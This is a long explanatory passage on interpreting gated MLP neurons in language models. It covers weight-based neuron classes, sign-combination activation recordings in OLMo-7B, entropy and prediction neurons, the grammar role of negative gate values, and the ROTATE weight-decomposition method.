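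The next step is to work out what the neuron does for each combination of signs of the gate value and the input value. In conditional enrichment neuron 28.9766, all three weight vectors point towards "well". If both values are positive, "well" is already likely and the neuron makes it more likely. If only one is positive, the neuron subtracts "well", but only weakly when the gate value is negative. If both are negative, the neuron adds a little "well" even though the residual stream points away from it. It helps to write these predictions down before reading any text, because almost any list of sixteen passages will suggest some explanation.

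The weights also give a rough guess at how often each combination occurs. Only the part of the stream that lies in the plane of the two reading vectors affects the signs. If θ is the angle between the reading vectors, the signs differ when this part falls into one of two wedges, each θ wide. For a stream with no preferred direction,

share of tokens with opposite signs = 2θ / 360° = θ / 180°

If the residual stream had no preferred directions, a neuron with orthogonal gate and input vectors would have gate and input values of opposite sign on 50% of tokens. Neuron 28.9766 has a gate–input cosine of 0.476, an angle of 62 degrees, so its two values should have opposite signs on about a third of tokens. This is only a baseline, because real residual streams have preferred directions.

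### Recording activations by sign combination

The model then runs on a large sample of text, and the program sorts every token by the signs of the two values:

```
for each text:
    for each token:
        z = gate value, u = input value
        a = Swish(z) * u
        s = (z > 0, u > 0)              # one of four combinations
        count[s] += 1
        if |a| is among the 16 largest seen for s:
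            keep the text and position   # at most once per text
```

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope, released in February 2026, on this principle. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, the April 2024 release of the model, on a random subset of its training data, Dolma. The subset has 45,734 texts, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, and slightly more than 20 million tokens in total. For each neuron and sign combination, they stored how often the combination occurred and the average and most extreme values of four quantities: the gate value, Swish of the gate value, the input value and the activation. They also kept the 16 texts with the most extreme values of each quantity.

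The run took about five days on a single Nvidia A100. An earlier run in 2025, which stored only each neuron's largest and smallest activations, took about 25 hours on an RTX A6000. The stored data cover all 352,256 neurons, but the website shows only a few of them. Making a page for another neuron takes 30 to 60 seconds and does not require running the model on the whole sample again. GLUScope doesn't directly support mixture-of-experts models.

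Dam and Gopalakrishnan left the first token of each text out of their measurements because a few activations there are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Values that large could fill the lists of top examples, so anyone repeating this on another model should consider leaving out the first token too.

The lists also cover only the strongest activations. If a combination occurs on 17% of 20 million tokens, its 16 examples come from the top of about 3.4 million cases. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a tool for GPT-2 Small, shows texts from several ranges of activation, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom half. Doing the same within each sign combination would show whether a pattern extends beyond the strongest cases.

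### Five neurons that fit their weights

The table lists the largest positive and negative activations that Gerstner and Schütze found for five of their six neurons, with the signs of the weights as published in 2025. Activation sizes can be compared only within a row, because they depend on the lengths of each neuron's vectors.

| Neuron | Class | Output vector | Largest positive | Largest negative |
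|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | enrichment | towards "review" | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | conditional enrichment | towards "well" | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | conditional depletion | towards "these" | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 30.10972 | proportional change | away from "when" | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 29.4180 | orthogonal output | towards "there" | 14.41 | −2.31 |

The enrichment neuron, 28.4737, reads "review" with both its gate and up vectors and writes it back to the residual stream. It activates most strongly on the line break after an e-book's description, just before the word "Reviews". The neuron reinforces a prediction already in the stream, as its class suggests.

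Neuron 28.9766 behaves much the same way, although the cutoff classifies it as conditional. It activates most strongly on "Oh" in a passage that continues ", well". Both reading vectors test for "well", so the gate checks for the same word again (double checking) rather than adding a separate condition.

The conditional depletion neuron, 29.10900, is harder to recognise from its class name, and the projection explains its activating text much better than the word "depletion" does. Both reading vectors point away from "these" and towards words like "today" and "nowadays", while the output vector points towards "these". The neuron therefore removes the direction "not *these*", which promotes "these" in the text. The strongest example is a sentence about how social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat". "These days" would be a natural continuation, although the actual next token is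 a full stop.

Neuron 30.10972 is a proportional change neuron whose gate and output vectors both point away from "when". Its input vector favours "when" over words like "timing" and "dates". If "when" is absent and time-related words are present, the gate value is positive and the input value is negative. The activation is then negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, which promotes "when".

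The neuron's strongest negative activation is on "at" in the ungrammatical text "puts you on multiple webpages at as soon as". Many of its other strong negative activations are also on "at" where "at once" would fit. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that paraphrasing software replaced "once" with "as soon as" or "when", which can mean the same in other sentences. They found one page online with "at when" in what looks like a paraphrase of the same passage. OLMo may have learned this error from its training data. The weights show that the neuron promotes "when" near words about time, but they don't indicate any link to faulty paraphrases.

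The orthogonal output neuron, 29.4180, reads "here" and related words, and writes "there". It activates most strongly on "or" in "here or there". As the class implies, it writes a different word from the one it reads, but the two words are closely related in meaning.

In all five neurons, the largest activation of one sign is 2.3 to 6.2 times the largest of the other, so looking only at the overall extremes would have been enough to find the main behaviour. This is not true of neuron 31.9634.

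### Neuron 31.9634

With the signs from the 2026 paper, the gate and input vectors of neuron 31.9634 both point away from "again" and its output vector points towards it. The cosine between the gate and input vectors is 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. By the wedge formula, the gate and input values should have opposite signs on about 25% of tokens, so the activation should usually be positive. Gerstner and Schütze also expected this from the weights.

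In GLUScope's recordings, the gate and input values had the same sign on at most 32% of tokens, compared with the 75% that the angle suggests. The gate value was positive and the input value negative on 67.7% of tokens, which gives a negative activation. Both were negative on 17.34%, and the two combinations with a positive input value made up the remaining 15%.

| Gate value | Input value | Effect on "again" | The strongest examples |
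|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | promotes it | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | suppresses it | the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | suppresses it, weakly | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | promotes it, weakly | "again" is the next word or a plausible one |

The largest activation with two positive values is 3.48, on "door" in a text that continues with "often". The second largest is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". Neither is related to "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2025) suggested that the residual stream is sometimes near "not *again*" for unrelated reasons, because a model represents more concepts than its stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The neuron would then correct an accidental shift away from "again". This is plausible, but they did not test it.

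The most common combination has the most extreme activation, −5.12. Here the input vector detects some "again" in the residual stream and the neuron removes it, often just before "meanwhile" or "instead". These words can begin a sentence much as "again" does, so the neuron may be making "again" less likely because it competes with them.

The clearest pattern is in the last row. Its strongest examples are on tokens such as "once", where "once again" would fit. There, "again" is already among the model's top candidates, and the neuron raises it further. The activations never exceed 1.58, so the lists of largest positive activations that older tools show would have contained only cases from the first row.

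Since Swish never falls below −0.28, an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate value requires an input value of −5.7 or lower. So the signal for "again" along the input vector is strong in these examples, even though the neuron's activation is small.

This is consistent with the class in one respect. In both of the first two rows, where the gate is open, neuron 31.9634 weakens whatever is already present along its input vector. At mildly negative gate values the effect reverses, as it did for the depletion neuron in the *review* example. The class name therefore doesn't describe the neuron's effect on the 17% to 32% of tokens with a negative gate value, which include the only tokens with an obvious connection to "again".

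The weights did not predict how often each sign combination occurs, possibly because the stream has a large component that most tokens share. For example, the gate vector (1, 0) and the input vector (0.72, 0.69) are 44 degrees apart. If the stream varies around (1, −3), the average gate value is 1 and the average input value is −1.35, so the two values have opposite signs unless a token is far from the average. This explanation is easy to check for neuron 31.9634, because the GLUScope data contain the average gate and input values for each sign combination.

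### How far six neurons can be trusted

All six neurons are easier to interpret than most. Gerstner and Schütze considered only neurons whose output vectors strongly favour or suppress a small set of tokens. OLMo-7B has 1,729 of these among its 352,256 neurons, or about 0.5%. Most are in the final layers, which is why all six come from there. Within each class, Gerstner and Schütze took the neuron whose vocabulary projection had the most extreme outliers, except for orthogonal output, where they chose the clearest neuron that suppresses tokens. They acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking and that their interpretations may not carry over to earlier layers or to neurons with several unrelated meanings.

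They also describe about forty other neurons, many of which they noticed because they activate on a particular name. The results for these are more mixed. Neuron 30.5372 activates on "Massachusetts" and promotes "Institute", which fits the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neuron 29.4101 reads "YouTube" with both reading vectors, suppresses the word itself and promotes "views" and "channels". Neuron 30.3143 reads words about officials and about uncertainty, but activates on "Philippines" for no apparent reason. Neuron 31.10424 suppresses "score" and activates on "Paris", and they write that they have no idea what is happening there.

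These case studies show that a neuron's class and vocabulary projection can explain its behaviour, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require drawing neurons at random from each class and depth, writing down predictions from the weights, and having someone else match the predictions to texts.

The closest published test is in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), which samples 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it but does not use the six classes. Its method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions whose vocabulary projections concentrate on a few tokens. A neuron with several meanings can have several such directions.

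A language model described each direction, then wrote 40 texts that match the description and 40 that don't. The description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. For gate vectors, the average pass rates were 71% and 58% in layers 18 and 22 of Llama, and 46% and 47% in layers 4 and 18 of Gemma. Chance was 17% to 25%. So gate vectors predict activations for ordinary neurons, though far from perfectly. The descriptions also drew on texts that activate the neuron, so weights alone might not achieve these pass rates.

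Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a simpler method in Gemma-2, which did much worse. They repeatedly took the top tokens of the plain projection and masked them before taking the next ones, and the resulting descriptions did no better than chance. Reading the top of a token list, as in the case studies, may therefore work mainly for neurons with one dominant meaning.

Avrahamy and colleagues write that they chose the gate vector over the input vector because the gating activation is mostly positive. Dam and Gopalakrishnan counted closed gates in models including the same version of Llama, and found that most gate values at ordinary tokens were negative. The two statements are compatible if Avrahamy and colleagues mean strong activations, which come mainly from positive gate values because Swish keeps its output small for negative ones. An analysis limited to strong activations can miss part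 of what a neuron does, as neuron 31.9634 shows.

### The input–output cosine and how often the gate opens

The recorded frequencies can also be used to check every neuron at once. Adding the frequencies of the two sign combinations with a positive gate value gives the share of tokens on which a neuron's gate is positive. Gerstner and Schütze computed this share for each neuron and found a strong negative correlation with cos(w_in, w_out).

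Their paper does not give the coefficient, but it includes a short script that calculates a Pearson correlation for one layer (layer 15 in the example). The script also reports a p-value, which is of little use because with 11,008 neurons even a correlation of −0.02 would be statistically significant. The sign convention can't have produced the result, because it affects neither the cosine nor the gate value.

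Neuron 31.9634 fits the pattern. Its input–output cosine is −0.85, and its gate value is positive on at least 67.7% of tokens, although most gate values in gated models are negative.

The correlation means that neurons at both ends of the cosine range tend to weaken what they read. Those with a negative cosine do so while the gate is open, and those with a positive cosine do so while it is closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how much each neuron contributes to an MLP layer's reduction of the previous layer's output. The strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the total reduction. The weakening neurons with open gates contributed a further 0.015 to 0.115, as a fraction of what the previous layer wrote, and those with closed gates contributed almost nothing. The strengthening neurons with open gates worked against the reduction by 0.012 to 0.069, which is how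 one group could account for more than 100% of it.

The same data can show whether a particular neuron strengthens or weakens its input direction on average. If the stream changes slightly along the input vector, the activation changes by Swish(gate value) times the change in the input value. Averaging Swish(gate value) over all tokens therefore gives the typical response, and its sign multiplied by that of cos(w_in, w_out) gives the typical direction. GLUScope stores the average of Swish for each sign combination, so the overall average is

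mean Swish = sum over the four combinations of (frequency × average Swish)

Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has a positive gate value on 10% of tokens, where its Swish averages 1, and a negative gate value on the other 90%, where its Swish averages −0.15. The overall mean is 0.1 − 0.135 = −0.035, so the neuron slightly weakens its input direction on average, although it strengthens that direction considerably on one token in ten. This calculation leaves out changes along the gate vector, which matter more when the two reading vectors are similar.

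### Grammar and negative gate values

Neuron 31.9634 does something interpretable at negative gate values, but it writes only weakly there. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the negative part of Swish matters to a model's performance. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026), they removed the negative gate values of a few neurons and tested the models' grammar.

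Kong and colleagues studied what they call Wasserstein neurons, whose gate values have an unusual distribution. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base on the text collection WikiText-2 and recorded each neuron's gate values. They rescaled these to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and measured their Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to become normally distributed. The top 1% of neurons in each layer counted as Wasserstein neurons. Neurons with a large distance also tend to give very different gate values to similar inputs, and selecting neurons by that property instead led to the same conclusions in Llama.

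In these neurons, Kong and colleagues replaced every negative gate value with zero and left positive ones alone. Swish(0) is 0, so the neuron adds nothing in two of the four sign combinations and behaves normally in the other two. They compared this with the same change in two control groups:

- The first was a random 1% of neurons in each layer, repeated ten times.
- The second consisted of the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distance, as many as it took to match the rise in perplexity (prediction error on text) that the main intervention caused. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

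The second control matters because any sufficiently damaging change would make a model worse at grammar.

Both grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, one grammatical and one not. The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering a broad range of phenomena. Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE) has about 350,000 pairs on three of them, including subject-verb agreement. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

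| Model | Test | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons (1%) | Matched perplexity | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

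Llama and Mistral fall almost to chance on TSE, while neither control lowers performance on it. The two models lose only about four to five points on BLiMP, so they keep most of their grammatical ability. In Llama, changing the early layers does the most damage. Changing only the first four layers raises the error by about 20% on negative polarity items, words like "ever" that usually need a negative context.

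Kong and colleagues also ran eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. In Llama, the Wasserstein intervention lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and the matched control by 10.6. In Mistral, the drops were 1.0 and 8.1 points. This supports their view that the negative gate values of these neurons are used for grammar in particular. The Qwen results fit this view less well. The Wasserstein intervention lowered scores on these tests by 2.0 points and the control by 1.7, and on BLiMP the two were less than a point apart.

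Kong and colleagues also tested whether the sign itself matters by making Swish's negative outputs positive without changing their size. This reverses a neuron's contribution whenever its gate value is negative. Doing this to the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than setting the negative values to zero did. For a neuron like 31.9634, the change would turn a small push towards "again" into a small push away from it.

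Kong and colleagues chose the Wasserstein neurons by the distribution of their gate values, without looking at the cosines between input and output vectors, so these neurons could belong to any of the six classes. Computing their classes would be quick and would show whether the grammar effect comes from enrichment neurons acting in reverse.

Trained SwiGLU models use negative gate values, but models trained without them may do just as well. Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative gate values from every neuron in their ten pretrained models, and all ten broke down, with losses between 3.9 and 13.3. But when they trained small models of 51 million parameters from scratch, those without the negative part reached a loss of 3.439 and those with it 3.441. Models may learn to use whatever gate values the activation function allows. This matters little for interpreting an existing SwiGLU model,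 since its neurons have already learned to write at negative gate values.

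## Comparing the classes with roles read from the output vector

The six classes describe how a neuron's three vectors relate to one another, but not what each vector represents. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which reports the input–output cosine for GPT-2, also contains a scheme that assigns roles to neurons from their weights alone. Gurnee and colleagues ignore what a neuron reads and sort it by how its output vector affects later parts of the model, such as the unembedding, the final normalisation or an attention head. Gerstner and Schütze applied both the six classes and these roles to OLMo-7B, where only 0.8% of the neurons received a role.

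### Five roles and the statistics that define them

Three of the roles depend on the cosines between a neuron's output vector and the unembedding vectors of all tokens. This gives one number z per token, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and three statistics summarise the distribution:

variance = mean of (z − μ)²
skew = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)³
excess kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Kurtosis is large when a few tokens lie very far from the rest, and subtracting 3 makes it zero for a normal distribution. The sign of the skew shows on which side the outliers lie. The roles are:

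- Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew. One in GPT-2 Medium raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, mostly years, and leaves other tokens almost unchanged.
- Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. One lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons have high variance. They push one large part of the vocabulary up and another down, for example tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.
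- Entropy neurons have a long output vector but a variance close to zero, so they hardly favour any token over another. A newer criterion is the share of the output vector's length that lies in directions the unembedding almost ignores.
- Attention deactivation neurons have an output vector that makes an attention head look at the first token.

The last role works because a head's attention at each position has to add up to 1. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter when it attends to the first token than when it attends to others, so a head that attends only to the first token is effectively off. To decide where to attend, the head multiplies the stream by its query matrix W_Q and compares the result with a key vector for each earlier token. Adding w_out to the stream therefore changes the first token's score in proportion to

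w_out · (W_Qᵀ k_first)

where k_first is the first token's key. Gurnee and colleagues tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 on one head in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's positive activations from the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew longer.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts prediction and suppression neurons in models that run the same block of layers several times, but treats the counts as secondary because they can't change from one pass to the next. A neuron's label among the six classes can't change between passes either, because any label that comes from the weights is fixed.

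### Why gating mixes up prediction and suppression

In GPT-2, a neuron's strong activations are positive, so an output vector that points towards "1970" makes "1970" more likely. A gated neuron can also have a strong negative activation, which suppresses the tokens that its output vector points towards. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron unchanged but reverses the skew, which changes the label. The flip doesn't change variance, kurtosis or the share of length in the ignored directions, so the partition and entropy roles still apply to gated models.

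As a workaround, Gerstner and Schütze multiply the skew by the sign of cos(w_in, w_gate). This has the same effect as the sign convention for the cosines, which flips every neuron whose gate–input cosine is negative so that its activation should usually be positive. They describe the result as "not very trustworthy" but still interesting.

Their six example neurons allow a small check. The table uses the signs published in 2025 and takes the sign of the skew from the side where the standout tokens lie.

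| Neuron | cos(w_gate, w_in) | Output vector | Role by the workaround | Effect of the strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | 0.53 | towards "review" | prediction | promotes "review" |
| 28.9766 | 0.48 | towards "well" | prediction | promotes "well" |
| 31.9634 | −0.72 | away from "again" | prediction | suppresses "again" |
| 29.10900 | 0.50 | towards "these" | prediction | promotes "these" |
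| 30.10972 | −0.45 | away from "when" | prediction | promotes "when" |
| 29.4180 | −0.03 | towards "there" | suppression | promotes "there" |

The workaround gives the right answer for four neurons. It fails for 29.4180 because the reading vectors are almost orthogonal, so the sign of their cosine is close to random. Its failure on 31.9634 is more worrying because that neuron's reading vectors are clearly aligned (after the flip). Gerstner and Schütze noticed that this neuron's activation often has the opposite sign to the one expected from its reading vectors. For neurons like these, we need recorded activations to tell whether they mainly predict or suppress.

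The workaround is also used to determine whether a neuron with a high attention score activates or deactivates its head, and it labels every such neuron in OLMo-7B as deactivating.

### The two schemes side by side in OLMo-7B

The number of neurons with each role depends on cutoffs. Gerstner and Schütze chose to have 1,000 partition neurons, which corresponds to a variance cutoff of 0.0007. They then raised the kurtosis cutoff until no partition neuron passed it, which took an excess kurtosis of 231. This is very strict. If 50,000 tokens follow a normal distribution except for ten outliers on one side, the outliers have to lie about 37 standard deviations from the mean to reach it. Ten outliers at 20 standard deviations give an excess kurtosis of only about 27. Entropy neurons had to be in the last layer and have an unusually large share of their output vector in the 40 directions that have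 the least effect through the unembedding, and two neurons stood out. For the attention role, the cutoff was a cosine of 0.71 between w_out and the direction that makes a head attend to the first token.

With these cutoffs, 349,521 of the 352,256 neurons have no output role. The table combines the typical and atypical neurons of each class.

| Class | Neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | Other role | Share with a role |
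|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 260 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.5% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 62 | 0 | 179 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Depletion | 847 | 187 | 0 | 112 | 2 attention | 35.5% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 87 | 1 | 37 | 2 entropy | 1.0% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 136 | 206 | 155 | 2 attention | 2.1% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 | 203 | 516 | 0 | 0.8% |

Orthogonal output neurons make up 63% of prediction neurons (826 of 1,319), not much more than their 55% share of all neurons. Depletion neurons are the exception, since 124 of the 243 typical ones (51%) are prediction or partition neurons, compared with fewer than 1% of all neurons. Part of this overlap must come from depth, because depletion neurons and neurons with an output role are both concentrated in the last layers. Repeating the table for single layers would show how much of the overlap is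 not explained by depth.

None of the depletion neurons counts as a suppression neuron, although the name "depletion" suggests removing a word from the prediction. In the 73 typical depletion neurons with the prediction role, the gate and input vectors both point away from the tokens that the output vector promotes. Judging by the weights, such a neuron switches on when the residual stream points away from a word, and then writes that word. However, neuron 31.9634 has the same geometry, and in practice it often suppresses "again".

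Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, but only one in 500 has an output role. Many of them probably write for later layers rather than directly for the vocabulary, so statistics over token cosines reveal little about them. The six classes still describe these neurons, because a neuron's own vectors can be compared at any depth. But the classes can't show which tokens a neuron affects or whether it acts through another component. For example, the four neurons listed under attention are split between depletion and proportional change, and their three cosines don't indicate that an attention head is involved.

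### How entropy neurons change the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons by looking for long weight vectors. Training penalises length, so a long vector should be useful. Neuron 23.945 of GPT-2 Medium has one of the longest, yet it has the smallest variance in its effect on token scores of any neuron in the model. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a neuron affects the output.

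They first showed that the unembedding has a near-null space, a set of directions in the stream that barely change any token's score. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix ranks the stream's directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the response drops to almost nothing for roughly the last dozen. If the columns of V₀ are these directions, the share of a neuron's output in them is

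ρ = |V₀ᵀ w_out| / |w_out|

and the entropy neurons have a ρ close to 1.

A neuron that writes to a direction that no token's score depends on can still change the output, because the final normalisation divides the whole stream by its size. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and after normalisation the first is the score of token A, the second is the score of token B, and the third is not used in any token's score. RMSNorm turns (2, 1, 0) into (1.55, 0.77, 0), which gives A a probability of 68% if A and B are the only tokens. If a neuron adds 4 to the third coordinate, the stream becomes (2, 1, 4), the scores shrink to 0.76 and 0.38, and the probability of A falls to 59%, though A is still the top token.

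To test this in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues ablated single neurons, replacing each one's activation with its average, and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much or most of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in Pythia and Phi-2, and in the gated models Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

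*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Entropy neurons seem to be stable after pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions share most of them, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

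Both entropy neurons of OLMo-7B are conditional depletion neurons, and for them combining the two schemes is more informative than using either alone. Their output vectors lie in the near-null space and their input vectors point largely the opposite way, so each neuron reads a component with little direct effect on any token's logit and shrinks it when the gate is open. If the component is large, this should shorten the stream and make the model more confident. This is only a prediction from the weights, because a large activation could overshoot and lengthen the stream instead. Other entropy neurons lengthen the stream. GPT-2 Medium has a pair of neurons whose output vectors have a cosine of −0.886, and raising the activation of one increases entropy while raising the other lowers it.

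Stolfo and colleagues also identified neurons that shift each token's score according to how common the token is. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise overpredicts common tokens. Someone reading only the output vector would probably have guessed that the neuron moves predictions away from those frequencies.

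### Entropy neurons and copying from the context

Entropy neurons matter, for example, when a passage appears twice. Attention heads that specialise in repetition (induction heads) let the model predict the second copy with great confidence. In GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378 activates strongly during the second copy and reduces this confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. They describe the neuron as a hedge, since it slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

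In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. Their prompts contain a false statement and then repeat it without the ending, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy the answer from the context (Italy), use what it learned in training (France) or give another answer. They ablated the entropy neurons in the last layer of five models and compared the effect with that of ablating 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

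They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect is real but small, and not quite the one in the Paris example. In Llama-3-8B only 0.5% of answers changed, though almost all the random sets changed fewer. Among answers that had been neither the copied nor the learned one, 6.2% switched to copying, against 0.2% for random neurons. But only 0.5% of learned answers switched to copying, less than the 0.9% for random neurons. Mistral-7B showed the reverse pattern: 2.2% of learned answers switched to copying (0.6% for random neurons), and none of the answers that had been neither copied nor learned did. The result also depends on the replacement value. Using each neuron's median instead of its mean reduced the change in Llama-3-8B to 0.1%, which 16% of the random sets matched or exceeded.

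Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively short output vectors, unlike those in GPT-2. A search for entropy neurons in a gated model should therefore use ρ and the variance, not length.

### Splitting a weight vector into several directions

The statistics so far treat an output vector as a single unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, a method that uses kurtosis to split each weight vector into several directions, called "vocabulary channels". They compared random neurons with neurons that earlier research had linked to a single concept. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 95% of the random neurons in OLMo-7B and 90% in Llama-2-7B. Kurtosis is also close to zero before training and rises sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learns.

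For a weight vector w, the procedure is:

```
tokens = whole vocabulary, minus known under-trained "glitch" tokens
repeat 50 times:
    h = random vector
    repeat until the loss settles (at most 3,000 steps):
        v = w - 2 * dot(w, h) / dot(h, h) * h    # reflect w
        z = dot products of v with the token vectors
        loss = -λ * log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 - cos(w, v)
        adjust h to lower the loss
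    save v as a channel
    remove every token with an extreme z from tokens
```

The first term of the loss rewards directions in which a few tokens stand out, the second penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. The reflection keeps the length of w fixed but can still reach any direction, because choosing h = w − v maps w onto any v of the same length. Removing tokens after each round is necessary, since without it 20 rounds kept finding nearly the same direction and accounted for only 19% of the vector's length, compared with 78% with removal.

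Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn from a large sample of activations to express the stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each neuron, the baseline used the 15 dictionary directions that best matched its gate vector. A description passes the first test, faithfulness, if texts written to match it activate the neuron more strongly than other texts do. In the second test, completeness, a language model received five descriptions and a text that activates the neuron, and had to pick the description of the channel that best matched the stream. The table shows results in per cent, using the better of two autoencoder variants in each case.

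| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Chance | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 71 | 49 | 25 | 55 | 44 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 58 | 46 | 20 | 49 | 41 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 55 | 42 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 47 | 37 | 24 | 60 | 49 | 20 |

ROTATE scores higher in every comparison, by 8 to 22 points. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the stream, not to decompose weights, and they gave only 15 directions per neuron, compared with ROTATE's 50. Still, ROTATE needs activations only to describe its directions, not to find them, and it recovers similar directions from different random starting points.

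The channels reveal tokens that an ordinary vocabulary projection misses. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the whole vector's projection. Their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, roughly the middle of the list, where tokens unrelated to the vector would also fall. We therefore can't tell from the ranks alone whether ROTATE uncovers concepts in the vector or constructs them nearby, so the tests on text are the important evidence.

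Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from gate vectors. The neuron's activation dropped towards zero on texts that matched the removed channel and stayed about the same on texts that matched another channel. This is good evidence that the channels separate different behaviours, although some of the effect follows from the matching method, which assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product.

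ROTATE takes far more compute than calculating cosines. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 6.7 hours on an Nvidia H100, so all 32 would take around nine days.

### What one cosine averages over

If a weight vector contains several concepts, the cosine between two weight vectors combines them all. Suppose the concepts have orthogonal directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, and

w_in = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …
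w_out = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + …

Then

cos(w_in, w_out) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|w_in| |w_out|)

Each concept that w_in and w_out share adds a positive term to their cosine if the signs agree and a negative one if they differ. For example, if w_in = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and w_out = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, their cosine is 0, and the neuron counts as orthogonal output if the gate vector is unrelated to both. But when the gate's factor is 1, the neuron adds half of u₁ again if the stream contains u₁, and removes half of u₂ if the stream contains u₂. It enriches one concept and depletes the other, but its class indicates neither effect. Sharing only some concepts also lowers the cosine. If each vector is an equal mix of four concepts and they have one in common, with the same sign, the cosine is 0.25.

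Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has two functions. Its activation reaches 2.76 on technical text about negative and positive values, and −4.53 on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE finds channels for both topics in all three weight vectors. The gate vector points towards both "negative" and "until", and the sign of the input value separates the two topics. The output vector points towards "negative" and "positive" but away from "until", so a negative activation promotes "until", "wasn't" and "wait". The first topic therefore contributes positively to the cosine between the gate and output vectors, and the second contributes negatively. Because these contributions partly cancel, the cosine understates how closely the gate and output are related for each topic.

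The classes are therefore not equally reliable. A cosine near 1 or −1 requires the two vectors to agree, or disagree, on nearly all their concepts. A cosine near zero can mean that the vectors have nothing in common, that they share a few concepts out of many, or that enrichment and depletion cancel. The orthogonal output label, which covers the largest class in OLMo-7B, is thus the least informative about what its neurons do.

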